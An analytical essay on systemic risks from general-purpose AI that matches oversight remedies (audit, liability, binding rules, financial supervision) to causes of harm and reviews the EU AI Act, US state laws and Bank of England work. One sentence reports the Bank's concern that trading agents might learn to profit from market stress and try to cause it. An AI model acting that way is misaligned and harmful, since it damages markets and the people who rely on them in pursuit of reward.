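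*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 kinds of risk and 50 sources of risk, based on a review of 86 academic documents. The kinds of risk show what is at stake, such as democracy or the environment, which a cause does not. A risk can have any number of sources, and Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks rarely have just one.

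But some of the 50 sources, such as development races and monoculture, help to explain why a harm occurs, while another, the difficulty of noticing harm, explains why it continues. Uuk and colleagues deliberately do not judge how plausible or important any source is. Their list also omits the loss of public knowledge to private chatbots, a danger that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues thought earlier classifications had overlooked.

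The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 documents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Timing is a useful addition because it shows a developer when to look for a problem.

Slattery and colleagues' definition of intent is less helpful here. They count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a terrorist's attack falls in the same group as a side effect that a manager foresees and regrets. On this definition, the decline of Stack Overflow became intentional as soon as AI developers expected it, even if none of them aimed for it. They classified 35 per cent of risks as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, but the first figure includes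 an unknown number of de Zwart's trade-offs. Both figures are shares of the risks that authors have written about, and do not measure how often such harms occur.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way. The five questions have not been tested this way either. Researchers could give several people the same documents about 20 past harms, specify the actor and the date in each case, and compare the answers. People would probably agree most about what an actor aimed at or foresaw, if the documents included internal messages, and least about what the actor would have done with better knowledge or a longer view, because nobody can observe a decision that was never made.

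## What each cause implies for oversight

If a factory's managers don't know that it pollutes a river, a water test may be all they need. If they know, but would lose business to cheaper rivals by fitting filters, another test will achieve nothing. Oversight of AI includes monitoring, audit, liability, regulation and agreements, and these also suit different causes:

| Cause | Remedy | Why it fits |
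|---|---|---|
| **Ignorance** | Testing, incident reports and monitoring of whole systems | They supply the missing facts |
| **Error** | Independent audit | An outsider is less likely to share the mistaken assumption |
| **Immediate interest** | Liability, and reviewers outside the commercial timetable | They bring later harm into the decision |
| **Composition effect** | Rules or agreements that bind all rivals | Nobody loses business by being careful |
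| **Tipping** | Action before the threshold | A small change can prevent a cascade but seldom reverses one |

The matches between causes and remedies rest on reasoning and individual cases, because nobody has tested the remedies against one another. A harm with several causes may need several remedies.

### Why each remedy fits

Testing can reveal a missing fact before release, and incident reports can reveal it afterwards. Reports are most useful when one body collects them. If a rare fault occurs once a year at each of 20 companies, each company may dismiss it as a fluke, but a regulator who receives all 20 reports will see a pattern. Other facts are about how systems interact, such as how two sellers' pricing rules combine, so someone also has to monitor different companies' systems together.

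People are less willing to report an incident if the report may cost them money. American aviation regulators therefore spare pilots some penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. AI regulators face the same tension, because liability encourages companies to be careful but also discourages them from reporting incidents.

Someone who has misread the facts may well misread them again, so an outsider should check for errors. That auditor must also be free to question the goal. Actuaries rated the health algorithm's cost predictions as accurate, but outside researchers found its flaw when they asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

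Auditors can have bad incentives. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their highest grade to some securities built from risky mortgages, under relentless pressure from investment banks. Rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse, according to Dennis Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Some of the agencies' analysts knew the securities were almost worthless. An AI auditor that relies on developers for its next contract could end up in the same position.

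Liability makes a company count future harm to other people as a cost to itself. Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns a company $10 million but has a 5 per cent chance of causing $400 million of damage to others. The expected damage is $20 million, so a company that must pay for all of it does better to wait. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 million, its expected cost is only $5 million, and it still gains by releasing early. Compulsory insurance could close the gap between the expected damage and the company's expected cost.

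The threat of a lawsuit may not affect managers who are too absorbed in a launch to think about it. They need a reviewer who can stop the release and whose pay does not depend on the launch date. Thompson describes how the agency that regulated American offshore drilling lacked this independence when an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 workers. The agency had to promote drilling as well as make it safe. The government later split it into three agencies.

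Rivals caught in a composition effect need assurance that the others will hold back too, and a rule for everybody can provide it. Legislatures, agencies and courts can make and enforce such rules within a country, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider regulators' lack of resources and competence the biggest obstacle. No authority stands above countries, so rival countries have to enforce any agreement themselves. When companies gain at other people's expense, as sellers do when their programs keep prices high, a government has to impose the rule.

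Timing matters most when one actor's choice can set off the next. In the earlier example of ten developers, a regulator who persuades the second to keep its safety test saves nine of the ten tests. Once all ten have dropped the test, persuading one developer to resume it may restore only that developer's test. Regulators can't know the thresholds beforehand, but they could require developers to give 90 days' public notice before dropping a test. The first notice might tempt others to follow, so the regulator would have to act within those 90 days.

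Merton's other two causes are harder to remedy. People who act on a fixed value may ignore facts and penalties, though a company's board can ask them in advance what evidence would change their minds. If talk of a race makes rivals hurry, verified reports about one another's safeguards may calm them, but reports about capabilities can make a close race more dangerous.

### Remedies that miss the cause

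Information can't solve every problem, though governments may be tempted to rely on it because it is cheap and few people object to it. Imagine 100 publishers that can each earn an extra £1 million a year by filling their websites with AI-written articles. Each publisher that does this slightly reduces readers' trust in all the sites, which costs all 100 publishers £20,000 each. If they all do it, each earns an extra £1 million but loses £2 million, leaving it £1 million worse off. Telling publishers this would not remove the incentive, because each would still gain £980,000 by going ahead, whatever the others did.

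Explaining these figures to the publishers would not stop them, because each would still gain by going ahead. A ban would leave each of them £1 million better off than if they all went ahead. A charge of more than £980,000 on any publisher that used such articles would have the same effect, since none would then use them. Showing legislators the figures could still help if it persuaded them to introduce the ban or the charge.

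A binding rule can make things worse when the cause is an error. If a regulator had required every American hospital to use whichever algorithm predicted costs best, the rule would have spread the mistake to hospitals that had avoided it. The mistake would also have become harder to discover, because no hospitals would have been left for comparison.

Heavier penalties are a poor way to prevent harms caused by complexity. No trading firm could have predicted the course of the 2010 flash crash, however large the fine. Fines might have persuaded some firms to trade less, but an automatic trading halt works even if nobody has foreseen the crash.

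### The problem of many hands

Liability depends on finding someone who caused the harm, which is difficult when many people contributed to it. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where people tend to blame either whoever is in charge or everybody together. He thought both answers distort responsibility, and proposed asking what each official caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

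Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose that a bond market collapses if at least six of ten banks sell at once, and that AI agents at all ten banks sell. If any one bank had held back, the market would still have collapsed. By the usual test, none of the ten caused the collapse.

Each bank could say that the others would have caused the collapse anyway. In his later work, Thompson objects that this excuse would clear every bank and leave nobody responsible. He would count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other acts that made it redundant. Each bank's sale would have been necessary for the collapse if only five others had sold, so all ten are causes.

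This identifies who contributed but not how much each should pay. One precedent is a 1980 California case about DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters could not show which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them claim damages from each company in proportion to its market share. Few courts have used this method for other products. It would be hard to apply to a fall in clerical employment, because no sales figure measures how much one developer's model contributed.

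Liability also weakens when the harm to each victim is small. Someone who overpays by 50p has little reason to sue, even if ten million other people overpay too, unless the law lets them sue together.

Thompson recommends describing the harm more narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for a whole market collapse, but one manager may be responsible for switching off the limit on her bank's sales. He accepts that the total damage can still far exceed what individuals deserve blame for.

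Thompson therefore wants particular people to be responsible for the structure itself. A legislature could appoint a body to watch how banks' trading agents interact and to change the rules when necessary. If the body ignored a known danger, the public would know whom to hold responsible, even though many banks had caused the damage. Its members would need to be independent and knowledgeable, which is hard to achieve because the people who know an industry best often share its point of view. Thompson suggests adding a council of citizens to challenge the experts, like the one set up in Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

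### What AI laws reach in December 2026

Most AI law deals with one developer or model at a time. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These are the most capable models, and any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is presumed to be one of them.

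To count as systemic under the Act, a risk must:

- be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models;
- have a significant impact on the EU market;
- be able to spread at scale through the products built on those models.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Act's definition covers a danger only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse than less advanced ones do. If thousands of employers rejected the same good applicants because those employers all used the same cheap, old model, the harm would probably fall outside the definition, however many people it affected. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but these too deal with each system separately.

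The Act's drafters did consider wider effects, mentioning in an explanatory passage quoted by Uuk and colleagues that a single event could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. But the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance specifies only four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other kinds of risk, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that these will receive much attention in practice.

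Hacker and colleagues prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, whose systemic-risk rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company's reach is probably a better guide to composition effects than how advanced its technology is. But each platform still assesses only its own service.

Three American states also regulate large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no state had required before.

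The state laws do little about composition effects. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the damage a single incident could do, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, so it doesn't cover a gradual loss of jobs or public knowledge. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a company can relax its precautions when its rivals do, provided that it publishes the change and gives a reason. Publication may still reassure companies that are willing to be careful if others are.

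No national law can bind rival countries. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. After the two presidents met in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some guardrails were necessary, but gave no details. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, an effective agreement needs a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish violations credibly. Nothing the two governments have announced provides the means to monitor or punish violations.

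The incident channel could help sooner by keeping one government from mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 to avoid similar errors, but it did not end their arms race.

| Measure | Causes it mainly reaches | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk** | Ignorance and error, with fines against immediate interest | Each of the most capable models |
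| **SB 53 and the RAISE Act** | Ignorance, with fines against immediate interest | Each large developer |
| **SB 315** | Ignorance and error | Each large developer |
| **US–China dialogue** | Error, and composition effects if it leads to a binding agreement | Interaction between two countries |

All four laws hold competitors to the same minimum requirements, so a developer does not fall behind its rivals by reporting incidents. That reduces the pressure to hide problems, but it does not limit how fast companies release models or how many of their customers depend on the same model.

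### How financial supervisors examine the whole system

Banking regulators learned from the 2008 crisis that checking each institution separately is not enough. In Britain, some supervisors check that individual firms are sound, while the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for dangers to the whole system. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) sets out the committee's view of AI. It explains that well-managed firms can still endanger the system together, particularly when they lack "sufficient information or incentives" to take account of that danger. A lack of information is ignorance, and a lack of incentives can produce a composition effect.

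Traders using similar AI models may all sell at once, a danger that a supervisor would miss by examining each fund separately. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell £1 billion of government bonds if prices fall sharply, but buyers can absorb only £4 billion. Any one fund's plan would work on its own, but if all ten sold together, there would be no buyers for £6 billion of the bonds.

The Bank looks for such problems by testing how the responses of many firms to the same shock would combine. Its current exercise, on private markets, is only the second of this kind. The Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank is also working with an international body on Project Logos, which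 puts AI agents in charge of investments in a simulated market. These exercises address the kind of ignorance that tests of a single agent cannot remove.

The Bank of England has some time to prepare. In an October 2026 survey described by Business Quarter, 22 per cent of the financial firms that answered in full had deployed agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had deployed any with broad autonomy. The committee still considers the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions. But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that shared technologies and providers are tying firms more closely together, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control groups of agents.

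Financial supervisors can also act before a crisis. In good times, the Financial Policy Committee can require all banks to build up extra capital as a cushion against losses, then lift the requirement when trouble comes. A bank that built up this cushion alone might lose business to its rivals, so applying the rule to every bank deals with the composition effect. Building the cushion early also makes a cascade of failures less likely.

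Supervision depends on what supervisors know and are willing to do. About half of the firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used. The Bank also says trading agents might learn that they profit from market stress and try to cause it. A test based on what firms say they would do in a crisis could miss this.

A 2023 law allows British regulators to supervise outside companies on which the financial system depends, which could include suppliers of AI models, once the Treasury, the finance ministry, has designated them. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Treasury had still not designated any in April 2026, though a minister expected the first decisions that year. A parliamentary committee also accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened, which the Bank denied. *Bank of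 England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, was warning that AI agents might need tighter regulation because they could react to stress in the same way.

No supervisor has a comparable view of other uses of AI. One that did would need to know which models hospitals, employers and government departments rely on, test how those systems respond to the same fault, and be able to impose rules on all their suppliers. It would also start with less information than the Bank of England has, because banks need a licence and report regularly on what they own and owe, while most businesses don't have to tell anyone which AI model they use.

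### When regulation backfires

Regulators can also cause harm that they did not intend. In January 2016 China introduced a rule to calm its stock markets. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of share prices fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7 per cent. When prices approached a limit, investors had a reason to sell while they still could, which pushed prices down faster. The rule closed the markets early on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it.

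The economist Albert Hirschman thought critics of reform exaggerate how often policies backfire in this way. In a 1991 book, he argued that governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it, as the Chinese regulator did within days.

The AI Act may need a similar correction. When better models appear, older ones may no longer count among the most advanced and could lose their classification as systemic risks without becoming any safer. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target. Developers have also learned to get more capability from less computing, which makes the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations a poorer guide to danger. The threshold is already being considered for revision.

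Hirschman's answer has limits. A trading rule that closes the markets attracts attention at once, but Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks from AI tend to build up gradually. A side effect of regulating them might appear just as slowly. Officials may also notice a perverse effect and keep the policy anyway, as they did with China's one-child policy. Some harms, such as a permanent loss of human control, would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

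These limits are a reason to set a review date for each new rule and collect evidence about its effects. They are a weaker reason to have no rules, because leaving an industry unregulated also has unintended effects, which officials may have no duty to look for.

### "Nobody intended it" as an excuse

A company that has caused harm may welcome the theory that nobody intended it. De Zwart warned that people too readily presume decision-makers did not know what would happen, and Thompson shows how to examine such excuses one at a time.

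Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee the exact mistake is still at fault if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. A developer that cut its testing from a month to a week could not have predicted which faults it would miss, but it should have expected to miss some.

Investigators who avoid blaming individuals can also make prevention harder. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame and wrote in its report that "information was not shared". Thompson objects that this does not identify who should have shared it, so nobody can tell which jobs to redesign. Investigators can find out who made each decision without calling for anyone to be punished, and regulators can learn from incident reports in the same way without making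 people afraid to speak up.

Companies in a race often say they have no choice, which Thompson takes to mean that all their choices were unpleasant. A developer might go bankrupt if it alone stopped releasing models, but it could still publish its test results, refuse the most dangerous uses and support a law that bound its rivals too. If it blames competition while lobbying against every such law, its excuse is weak. It may have good objections to a particular bill, but it should then be able to describe one it would accept.
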